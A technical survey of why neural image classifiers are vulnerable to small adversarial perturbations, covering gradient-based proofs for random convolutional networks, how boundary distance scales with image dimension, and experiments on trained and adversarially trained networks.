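1. The derivative of the output with respect to any one neuron at $x$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$. The final layer spreads its weight evenly over $N$ values, and the logarithm accounts for the largest of them.
2. The vector of all slopes in a layer changes by at most a constant in Euclidean length, because $\sigma''$ is bounded.
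3. No layer stretches any vector by more than a constant factor.

Multiplying a vector of length $R$, entry by entry, by a vector whose entries are at most $m$ in absolute value gives a vector of length at most $mR$. The gradient therefore changes by at most order $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$ anywhere in the ball, which goes to zero as the number of positions grows. Unlike Bartlett and colleagues, Daniely and Mehalel don't need a grid over the ball, because once they have bounded the layers' stretching factors, the estimate holds at every point in the ball.

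The attacker takes a step of length $2a/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, where $a$ is the bound on the output. The gradient changes by at most a third of the lower bound on its norm, so the output falls by at least $4a/3$ and changes sign.

### Splitting a convolution into frequencies

The proof still needs the third quantity, the largest factor by which a random convolution can stretch a vector. This is its largest singular value. (The singular values of a matrix are the lengths of the semi-axes of the ellipsoid to which it maps the unit ball.)

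A Fourier decomposition makes this manageable. For each frequency there is a wave $\chi$ that takes values on the unit circle in the complex plane and satisfies $\chi(g+h) = \chi(g)\chi(h)$. If the input is this wave times a fixed channel vector $v$, so that $x(g) = \chi(g)v$, then

$$(\Lambda x)(g) = \chi(g)\,P_\chi v, \qquad P_\chi = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi(g_i)\,W_i .$$

The output is the same wave times another channel vector, so a convolution does not mix frequencies. Its singular values are those of all the small matrices $P_\chi$ taken together. In the example with 64 channels, one matrix with 65,536 rows and columns becomes 1,024 matrices, each with 64 rows and columns.

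Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, used this decomposition to compute the singular values exactly. For the layer in the example, their method takes roughly a million times less arithmetic than working with the full matrix. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) gives the version of the decomposition for layers whose numbers of input and output channels differ.

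For random weights, each block looks like an ordinary fully connected layer. The factors $\chi(g_i)$ have absolute value one, so the entries of $P_\chi$ are independent Gaussians (complex ones for most frequencies) with mean square $1/c_0$. In the first layer, the singular values of such a block lie roughly between $1-\sqrt{c_1/c_0}$ and $1+\sqrt{c_1/c_0}$. Daniely and Mehalel cover the unit sphere of each block with a grid whose size is exponential in the number of channels, rather than in the number of channels times the number of positions. The failure probability for a single block is small enough that the sum over all $n$ frequencies is still small.

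The 1,024 blocks act on separate parts of the input, but they are not statistically independent, because the 4,096 entries in each block come from the same 36,864 weights. Adding up the blocks' failure probabilities doesn't require independence.

With probability 0.99, every singular value lies between 0.05 and 30. The upper limit is very loose, since with 64 channels on both sides and 1,024 positions, a standard concentration estimate puts the largest singular value below about 2.6 with the same probability. About 0.6 of that bound comes from taking the worst case over all frequencies. This part grows as $\sqrt{2\ln n/c_0}$, so with far fewer than $\ln n$ channels, some frequency would probably be stretched much more than the others.

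Real networks usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around at the edges. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the Fourier decomposition no longer holds in that case. The upper limit on the singular values still holds, because a zero-padded convolution gives the same result as placing the image on a slightly larger wrap-around grid, filling the margin with zeros, convolving, and discarding the outputs in the margin. Adding zeros and discarding outputs can't make a vector longer. The main theorem needs only this upper limit, and the lower bound on the gradient should lose no more than a constant factor at the edges.

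### A 32 by 32 colour image

A 32 by 32 colour image has $n$ = 1,024 positions and three channels. The natural logarithm of 1,024 is 6.9, so even if every constant in the theorem were one, the image would need seven channels. The number of channels would also have to fall from three in the first layer, but image networks usually raise it to dozens.

The constants in the proof make the conditions much harder to meet. The number of channels must fall by a factor of 20,000 per layer, and the layer with the fewest channels must have at least 400 million times $\ln n$ of them. Since no layer may have more channels than positions, a network with a single convolutional layer needs a grid of about 16 million by 16 million positions.

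Much of this is avoidable, because the factor of 20,000 is needed only for the lower limit on the singular values, which the main theorem doesn't use. Daniely and Mehalel note that the upper limit holds even if the number of channels doubles from one layer to the next. The lower bound on the gradient would still require about 2,400 channels at 1,024 positions for a failure probability of 1%. The bound on the gradient's change is looser still, and with the softplus it becomes useful only when the last convolutional layer has more than $10^{30}$ neurons.

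As an asymptotic statement, the theorem describes networks whose inputs have many channels, as the feature maps inside an image network do. A map with 256 channels on a 16 by 16 grid would have enough channels if the constants were one. But a small change to a feature map need not correspond to any small change to the image. The theorem better fits a network whose first layer cuts the image into separate 4 by 4 patches and treats each patch as one position. A 32 by 32 colour image then has 64 positions with 48 channels each, and $\ln 64$ is only 4.2.

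In attacks on random convolutional networks, De Palma and colleagues found the $1/\sqrt d$ rate with three channels, the number in ordinary colour images. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that, in a ReLU network of convolutional and fully connected layers at initialisation, the Euclidean norm of the gradient does not depend on $d$, whatever the number of channels. The proof assumes that half of the neurons are inactive, independently of the weights. The paper also finds that average pooling dampens the gradient, because its weights are smaller than the usual random ones. It remains to be proved that, with few channels, the gradient is stable enough for a step to reach the boundary.

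### Why the rate is optimal, and the ReLU conjecture

Daniely and Mehalel argue that $1/\sqrt d$ is essentially the smallest possible order, because no theorem that holds for random linear classifiers can guarantee a smaller one. The networks they study include linear ones, since the identity function satisfies all the conditions on the activation.

For the nonlinear networks, the stable gradient also gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, as in the proof by Bartlett and colleagues. This bound is close to the first-order distance, so the gradient step is almost as short, in Euclidean distance, as the best attack.

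Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would prove the same theorem for the ReLU. A rough count supports this. If the hidden layers have comparable numbers of neurons, of order $N$, and only a small share of them have inputs near zero, then a bounded movement can switch at most about $N^{2/3}$ neurons in a layer, as in two-layer networks. The resulting change in the vector of slopes has length at most about $N^{1/3}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$ gives a gradient change of order $N^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln N}$, which still goes to zero, though slowly.

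Blank areas of an image make a proof harder because first-layer neurons that read only blank pixels have inputs of exactly zero, so a tiny perturbation can switch any of them on. A proof would need a condition on the image or a separate treatment of these neurons. Daniely's 2025 theorem for convolutional ReLU networks avoids the problem by assuming that every pixel's channel vector has the same norm.

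### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

For networks with residual (skip) connections, the lower bound and the attacks of De Palma and colleagues support the $1/\sqrt d$ rate, but there is no matching upper bound. The gradient theorem in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* does not cover skip connections because they violate its assumption about the variance of the weights. According to the paper, the same principles should still apply.

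Normalisation layers rescale the signal inside a network. One common type, batch normalisation, uses averages over a batch of images. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found that it reduced the robustness of trained networks by double-digit percentages on five datasets. They relate this to an earlier theoretical finding that batch normalisation makes gradients explode. A larger gradient at the same output shortens the first-order distance, but not necessarily the true distance, as very deep ReLU networks show.

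In an attention layer, the output at each position is a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the input. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the slope of standard dot-product attention is unbounded over the whole input space, because it can grow with the sequence length and the size of the input. Dividing the output by a global slope, as Dirksen and colleagues do for ReLU networks, therefore gives no lower bound on the distance. The slope near a fixed input is finite, so a local argument is still possible.

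Daniely's rotation argument would give an upper bound for a narrow class of attention networks, although he doesn't state this. An attention layer without biases or position vectors is an odd function, because reversing the sign of every input leaves the attention weights unchanged and reverses the sign of the output. If the other layers are odd too and the first layer applies one Gaussian matrix to every image patch, his proof applies with the patch's coordinates as channels. A 224 by 224 photograph split into 16 by 16 patches has 768 channels and 196 positions. With probability 90%, its label then changes within 2.5% to 35% of the image's length, depending on how varied the patches are. Practical attention networks usually have position information and activations that aren't odd, and there appears to be no gradient-step theorem for them.

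## Experiments on image size and on trained networks

The theorems about random networks predict that the relative distance to the decision boundary falls as $1/\sqrt d$, but whether this holds in trained networks has to be tested experimentally. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions and measured how large a perturbation was needed to change the label a network assigned.

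### The same pictures at four resolutions

Most earlier comparisons used datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images differ in much more than size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so $d$ runs from 12,288 to 480,000 while the content stays the same. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
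- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They trained four architectures on each dataset at each size. Three are convolutional networks (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50) pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The fourth is a small fully connected classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI whose weights stayed fixed. Each architecture had four versions: one with ordinary training, one also trained on attacked images, and two that first clean up the input, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising program.

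The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the training loss in many small steps, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. The study measured perturbation size by mean squared error, $\text{MSE} = \|\delta\|_2^2/d$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each network it reports $\text{MSE}_{90}$, the size at which the attack succeeds on 90% of the images the network classifies correctly. As with every attack, the result is only an upper bound on the true distance.

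If the $\ell_2$ distance stays constant as $d$ grows, as in random networks, the MSE falls as $1/d$, which makes it 39 times smaller for the largest images than for the smallest. If the relative distance stays constant instead, the MSE doesn't change.

On Food-30, $\text{MSE}_{90}$ fell in all 16 networks, by factors of 5 to 28. On ResynthDB, the factors ranged from 6 to about 340. For the most robust network at each size, the drop was about 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and 22-fold on ResynthDB. The following table gives some of the results as $\ell_2$ distances.

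| Dataset and network | Fall in $\text{MSE}_{90}$ | $\ell_2$ distance at 64 pixels | $\ell_2$ distance at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, MobileNet | 28-fold | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 8-fold | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 trained on attacked images | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 8-fold | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |

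MobileNet on Food-30 behaves much like a random network, with an $\ell_2$ distance between 0.38 and 0.46 at all four image sizes. ResNet-50 loses relative distance more slowly on the same photographs, but faster than the random-network scaling predicts on ResynthDB. Over the 16 networks, the median fall in MSE is about 13-fold on Food-30 and 33-fold on ResynthDB, which corresponds to scaling as $d^{-0.7}$ and $d^{-0.95}$. Trained networks do become easier to fool as images get larger, but the rate depends on the task and the architecture.

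Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest on ResynthDB because the classification relies on weaker cues. This is plausible, since a network that recognises a generator by faint traces in the pixels should also be sensitive to faint changes. At 400 pixels, the root-mean-square change that fools the ordinary ResNet-50 is about 6% of one intensity step in an 8-bit image.

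Larger images have more coordinates, but they also contain more detail, and the networks tend to classify them more accurately. The CLIP classifier resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. Its $\text{MSE}_{90}$ still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB as the original images grew, so the encoder's input dimension can't be the cause. That leaves the extra detail in the larger images, or the extra freedom that an attacker has in them.

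### Real image classes are too localised for the concentration theorems

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would explain an effect of dimension if each class were spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary most. From the volume of the box they computed

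$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{d},$$

so that $e^{-\lambda}$ is the geometric mean of its side lengths.

A box in $d$ dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than $d$ images. The experiments therefore used images of only 32 to 96 pixels per side, and flips, rotations, crops and similar changes expanded every class to at least 30,000 images. On VegSeed, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels, so the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

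The density of a class must then be at least $e^{\lambda d}$ somewhere, and with a density that high the cube theorem guarantees nothing until the MSE exceeds about $\lambda/\pi$. Even for $\lambda = 0.80$ this is an average change of half the full pixel range. The perturbations that fooled the networks had an MSE below 0.001. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also correct the theorem itself. Its proof supports an exponent of $-\pi\varepsilon^2$, while the published statement has $-2\pi\varepsilon^2$. For evenly spread images, the share within distance 0.5 of another label is then at least 85%, instead of 93%.)

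The trend in $\lambda$ is probably somewhat exaggerated. At 96 pixels a class has barely more images than dimensions, which makes the box too thin in many directions. By a rough calculation, this alone would raise $\lambda$ by about 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels if the images were independent noise. The actual images are altered copies of a few hundred originals, which are far from independent, so the true error may be larger. But the bound fails by so much that it would still fail after a large correction.

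The study relies on a theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, which shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised in this sense. Localisation alone is not enough, because the classes must also be far apart, and nobody has a practical way to verify that for photographs. The measured decline in distance is therefore still unexplained, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the architecture of neural networks.

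### The cost of reaching a chosen label

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular one, so it generally needs a larger perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. Suppose every label covers at least a fraction $V_0$ of the cube. Expanding the target's region by

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

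makes it cover half the cube, and from there the usual isoperimetric argument applies. For 15 labels of equal volume, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.93, whatever the dimension.

The targeted attack needed 3.8 times the MSE of the untargeted one on VegSeed at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400 pixels. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 but ended at 3.9, which the study attributes to numerical noise in very small perturbations. Distance scales with the square root of MSE, so a chosen label is about 1.5 to 2 times as far away as the nearest wrong one. For the hardest target in each dataset, the factor is between 1.7 and 2.5. An attacker who wants a specific mistake therefore needs only a moderately larger perturbation, and no pair of source and target classes was practically out of reach.

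The falling ratio on VegSeed and Food-30 supports the study's theorem, in which the ratio approaches one, less strongly than it seems to. The study presents the result as agreement, but the theorem holds the MSE of the untargeted attack fixed while $d$ grows, so the untargeted $\ell_2$ distance grows as $\sqrt d$ and a constant extra distance of 0.93 becomes negligible. In the experiments, the MSE fell and the $\ell_2$ distance grew by at most a factor of 2.6, so a constant extra distance would still matter at 400 pixels. In a random linear classifier with a fixed number of classes, the ratio doesn't depend on $d$.

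### How far the boundary is from a CIFAR-10 image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) kept the image size fixed and mapped the boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, an optimiser searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They describe the distances as empirical upper bounds.

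For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, 46% of the images were within $\ell_2$ distance 0.1 of the decision boundary and 98% were within 0.25, so the median distance is a little above 0.1. A typical CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 30, so the median distance is about 0.4% of the image's norm.

For a random linear classifier with ten outputs, to match the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the median relative distance at this dimension is about 0.5%, or 0.16 for an image of length 30. The median with two classes is larger, 1.2%, because there is only one boundary, whereas with ten classes the distance is to the nearest of nine. By this comparison, ordinary training has brought the boundary only slightly closer than it is with random weights.

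The shape of the boundary is less like that of a random network. The tenth perpendicular direction still reached the boundary within 0.25 for 89% of the images, and the search found all 50 directions for every image. In an exactly linear classifier with ten classes, an exact search could find at most nine, because the differences between the ten outputs depend on only nine independent directions. The trained network's boundary must therefore bend around the image. Paiton and colleagues found that it curves both toward and away from the image at every boundary point they examined, and that the curvature was larger along the adversarial directions than along random ones.

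They also sampled random directions inside these subspaces and found that the distance grew slowly and smoothly as the subspace got larger, which is evidence against the early view of adversarial examples as isolated pockets. They left out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the directions in the ordinary network. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results, and the training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did.

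### Earlier comparisons with random networks

De Palma and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks directly in 2021. They trained the small residual network from their random-weight experiments on tasks with two classes. The task was to separate odd from even digits on MNIST, and airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from the other five categories on CIFAR10. All the networks reached more than 98% accuracy on their training images.

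On MNIST, the median $\ell_1$ distance from training and test images to the decision boundary hardly changed with training, although it shrank for images of random noise. On CIFAR10, it shrank by roughly a factor of three for all kinds of images. De Palma and colleagues suggest that digits on a uniform black background are easier to place far from the boundary than animals and vehicles photographed from many angles. They also cite overfitting as a possible cause, since accuracy on CIFAR10 was 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. A network that overfits may base its predictions on noise-like signals, which a small perturbation can alter.

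In their MNIST experiment, Daniely and Schacham used the same odd-or-even task, networks of depth two to eight and digits rescaled to length 28. They flipped most labels within a distance of a few units, which is several times the 0.67 for a random linear classifier. This seems to conflict with the MNIST result of De Palma and colleagues, but 0.67 is an exact distance, while a simple attack can considerably overshoot the distance to the boundary. The comparison by De Palma and colleagues is fairer because they attacked trained and untrained networks of the same architecture.

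Unlike these experiments, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) varied the image size for trained networks, to test a prediction about gradients. If an attacker may change every pixel by about the same amount at any resolution, the allowed $\ell_p$ size of the perturbation grows as $d^{1/p}$. To first order, the increase in the loss is then proportional to $d$ times the typical size of one gradient coordinate, whichever $\ell_p$ norm the attacker uses. For a network to stay equally robust as images grow, its gradient coordinates must therefore shrink as $1/d$. With standard random initialisation they shrink only as $1/\sqrt d$, so vulnerability grows as $\sqrt d$.

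In that paper's experiments, the growth with $d$ persisted after both ordinary training and training on PGD-attacked images. Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier weight on robustness during training, weakened the growth and eventually eliminated it. The networks also had very different gradient norms on training and test images. The paper takes this as a sign that, away from the training data, networks may return to gradients like those at initialisation. Continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could add a few points of test accuracy, but it severely damaged robustness.

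### Enlarged digits and repeated pixels

Defences worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and some researchers had concluded that robustness is fundamentally harder in high dimension. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether dimension itself was responsible. The recorded distances suggest that it explains only a small part of the difference. If the relative distance falls as $1/\sqrt d$, going from $d$ = 784 to 3,072 should halve it. But the average distance of 1.3 that Gilmer and colleagues measured on MNIST is 14% of a digit's length, more than thirty times the 0.4% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

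To separate dimension from content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical copies. This leaves the best achievable relative distance unchanged, because any classifier for small digits also works on large ones if it first averages each block, and any classifier for large digits also works on small ones if it first enlarges them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive because the setting is so simple.

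The simple setting shows how this result fits with the $\sqrt d$ growth of vulnerability at initialisation. Repeating each pixel $k$ times increases the dimension from $d$ to $kd$. A linear classifier with weights $w_j$ can then be adapted to classify the enlarged image in two natural ways.

Averaging the copies gives each copy of pixel $j$ the weight $w_j/k$ and leaves the output unchanged. The $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is also unchanged, because $k$ copies of $|w_j|/k$ add up to $|w_j|$, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance stays the same. The $\ell_2$ norm falls by a factor of $\sqrt k$, so the $\ell_2$ distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$, as does the image's length.

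*Drawing fresh random weights.* Each copy gets its own Gaussian weight with variance $1/(kd)$. The $k$ weights for one pixel add up to a Gaussian with variance $1/d$, so the typical output is again the same. The weights have random signs and partly cancel in the output, but an attacker can push each copy in the direction of its weight's sign. The $\ell_1$ norm of the weights therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance falls by the same factor.

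For MNIST-sized digits with pixel values of +1 and −1, the median distances are as follows.

| Size after enlargement | $k$ | $\ell_\infty$, averaging | $\ell_\infty$, fresh weights | Relative $\ell_2$, averaging | Relative $\ell_2$, fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 56 × 56 | 4 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 112 × 112 | 16 | 0.030 | 0.0075 | 2.4% | 0.6% |

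The two classifiers receive the same images at the same input dimension and differ only in how they spread their weights over the copies of each pixel. With fresh weights, a fraction $1-1/k$ of the squared length of the weight vector comes from differences between the weights on copies of the same pixel. These differences don't affect the output on any enlarged digit, because its copies are always equal, but an attacker can exploit them by making the copies unequal. A higher input dimension makes a network vulnerable to the extent that its weights respond to directions in which the data don't vary.

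A higher-resolution photograph is roughly an enlarged copy with some new detail, and neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. The results on Food-30 lie between the two cases in the table. From 64 to 400 pixels, the $\text{MSE}_{90}$ would have stayed the same with averaging and fallen 39-fold with fresh weights. For the median network, it fell 13-fold. The comparison is loose because a convolutional network has the same number of filter weights at every image size. The example also can't explain why the $\text{MSE}_{90}$ of some networks on ResynthDB fell by much more than a factor of 39. Those networks probably use pixel-level detail that exists only in the larger images.

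### Adversarial training at a fixed dimension

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images also get their correct labels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* shows what this does to the gradient. Suppose the training loss is the average of the losses on the clean image and on one attacked with an $\ell_p$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. To first order, this equals the ordinary loss plus the penalty

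$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the clean image. The distance to the boundary is roughly the output divided by the size of its gradient, so a network that keeps its outputs large while its gradients shrink has a more distant boundary.

In the example of the repeated pixels, the penalty shrinks the differences between the weights on copies of the same pixel. These differences don't affect the output on clean images, so shrinking them doesn't reduce accuracy there. For a given sum of the weights on one pixel, their $\ell_2$ norm is smallest when all the copies have equal weights. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks therefore pushes the fresh-weights classifier toward the averaging one and can recover the whole factor of $\sqrt k$. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights of all copies by the same amount,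 so the differences between them stay as they were at initialisation.

Paiton and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072. One of their two ResNet-50 networks was trained on perturbations of $\ell_2$ size 0.5. The table shows accuracy under the closest perturbation the search found.

| $\ell_2$ size of perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
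| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

Adversarial training increased the median boundary distance from a little above 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, well above the 0.16 for a random linear classifier with ten classes. It also made the boundary flatter, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4.5 points.

A failing attack would produce the same pattern as a distant boundary, as happened with networks that resisted only single-step attacks. The figures for the ordinary network are still valid upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, since every successful attack proves that a boundary is at least that close. The figures for the adversarially trained network show only that this search found no closer boundary.

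With that reservation, the measurements contradict any claim that input dimension alone determines how fragile a network is. On Food-30, adversarial training raised the $\text{MSE}_{90}$ of ResNet-50 at 400 pixels by a factor of 33, which more than offsets the 8-fold loss from the increase in image size. The adversarially trained network at $d$ = 480,000 tolerates about four times as much MSE as the ordinary one does at $d$ = 12,288.

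But the decline with image size continues under adversarial training. One reason may be that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues limited the training attack to 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step has a fixed $\ell_2$ length, as is common for this attack, the networks never trained on perturbations longer than 2, and a perturbation of that length is smaller relative to a larger image. A training budget that grew with the image's $\ell_2$ norm might flatten the decline, but the study doesn't test this.

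Networks with a more distant boundary can still be vulnerable to small changes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the most robust of the networks on Food-30 at 400 pixels, yet a root-mean-square change of about two of the 256 brightness levels is enough to change its classification of 90% of the photographs it classifies correctly.

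## Which part of the scaling survives training: theorems

The theorems about random weights describe a network before training, so they can't by themselves explain the distances measured in trained networks. The Bayesian extension of De Palma and colleagues covers one idealised form of training, but only if the correct labels also come from a random network. Under gradient descent on ordinary labels, a short distance to the boundary can survive because the weights barely move, or because they keep their random initial values in directions where the data don't vary. Training can also create a short distance by converging to a fragile solution when a robust one exists.

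### Weights that barely move

In lazy training, a very wide network fits its training labels while each neuron's weights change only slightly, because many small coordinated changes add up to a large change in the output. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) that the $1/\sqrt d$ rate survives lazy training in two-layer ReLU networks.

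The theorems assume inputs of length one and initial weights of variance one, which is the usual scaling with a factor of $\sqrt d$ moved from the input to the weights. The output weights are fixed random signs divided by $\sqrt m$. A network is in the lazy regime if every neuron's weight vector is within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its initial value, for some constant $C_0$. With $C_0 = 10$, $d = 784$ and 100,000 hidden neurons, this limit is 0.03, about 0.1% of the vector's initial length of 28. But each of the $m$ neurons can change the output by up to $C_0/m$, so together they can change it by up to $C_0$, compared with a typical initial output of about 0.5.

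The theorem guarantees that, for a fixed input, one gradient step of length $O(1/\sqrt d)$ changes the label in every lazy network simultaneously, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the initial weights. This holds however the network is trained, so adversarial training can't produce a robust network without moving the weights out of the lazy regime. A corollary extends the result to any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere. With probability at least $1-10\gamma$, perturbations of this order (up to logarithms) cause errors on at least 90% of inputs. An earlier convergence proof for adversarial training of wide networks assumed that a robust network exists near the initial weights, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false.

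The proof extends the three bounds of Bubeck and colleagues to all lazy networks. The output changes by at most $C_0$. Only about $C_0\sqrt m$ neurons can switch on or off at the given input, a vanishing share of the layer, so the gradient's norm remains at least $\sqrt d/4$. The gradient also stays nearly constant over the length of the step. The distance to the boundary can therefore grow roughly in proportion to $C_0$, but it still scales with the input dimension $d$ at the same rate.

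The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. At $d = 784$, the minimum width is 8.8 million neurons. If the constant is one, no width satisfies both bounds until $d$ reaches about three million.

Experiments at ordinary sizes still follow the predicted rate. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and all had test errors below 1%. They shrank the images to as few as 25 pixels and stopped training if the weights left the lazy regime. The shortest step along the gradient that changed the label, relative to the image's length, fell as $1/\sqrt d$. This relative step grew when they allowed a larger $C_0$.

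They also ran adversarial training, moving the weights back into the allowed region after every step. With 1,000 neurons and $C_0 = 10$, accuracy under attack fell to zero once perturbations were slightly longer than $5/\sqrt d$. At $d = 784$, that is 18% of the image's length, several times the 2.4% for a random linear classifier. When they let the weights move slightly farther than $25/\sqrt m$, the networks resisted every attack of length 0.2. For 1,000 neurons, this limit is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. The robust networks were therefore still close to initialisation in the ordinary sense, which is not enough for the theorem.

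Multiplying all of a ReLU network's weights by a positive number leaves its labels unchanged, so the theorem also covers any network that becomes lazy after such a rescaling. The theorem still doesn't cover many practical networks. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that networks often operate far from the lazy limit, in a regime where training changes their internal features. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling a network's output down promotes this feature learning, while scaling it up makes training lazier.

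### Directions in which the data don't vary

Training may change a network a great deal and still leave part of every weight vector unchanged. In the enlarged digits, for example, it leaves the differences between the weights on copies of the same pixel unchanged. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) work out the same mechanism for a nonlinear network in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*.

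They assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ directions perpendicular to the data. The network is $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, with ReLU activation, the usual initial weights of variance $1/d$, and fixed output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Training is by gradient descent on the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights is

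$$-\,\frac{y\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)}{1+e^{y f(x)}}\;x .$$

For a training example $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a number times $x$. Every update to $w_i$ is therefore a combination of training examples and lies in $P$, the subspace that contains them, whatever the labels and however long training lasts. The component $w_i^\perp$ perpendicular to $P$ keeps its random initial value. It has no effect on the output for any input in $P$, so the training loss does not depend on it.

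An attacker doesn't have to stay in $P$. At an input in $P$, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to the subspace is the sum of $a_i w_i^\perp$ over the active neurons. Which neurons are active depends only on the components inside $P$, and these are independent of the $w_i^\perp$. The sum is therefore a Gaussian vector in $\ell$ dimensions. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active, its length is about

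$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}} .$$

Melamed and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct to within a factor of $\sqrt 2$, where the upper and lower bounds each fail with probability at most $e^{-\ell/16}$. If the data fill only a fixed fraction of the dimensions, the gradient stays of order one, as in a random network.

For example, CIFAR-10 has $d$ = 3,072, and Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of its images. If the images are projected onto those directions and scaled to length $\sqrt d = 55.4$, then $\ell$ is 2,856, and with half of the neurons active the perpendicular gradient has length $\sqrt{0.5\times0.93} = 0.68$. Before training, the median output is 0.48, so the boundary is about 0.70 away. If training raises the output on an image to 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence under the logistic loss, the boundary is,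 to first order, 5/0.68 = 7.3 away, or 13% of the image's length. The distance is about ten times what it was before training, only because the output is about ten times larger.

The rate survives if outputs grow slowly with dimension. Melamed and colleagues argue that they do, at least for the examples with the smallest correct outputs. The training signal shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so after a number of steps polynomial in $d$, these outputs should be at most of order $(\ln d)^2$. But at $d$ = 3,072, $(\ln d)^2$ is 64, which would allow a distance of 95, longer than the image vector, so the argument is useful only for much larger $d$.

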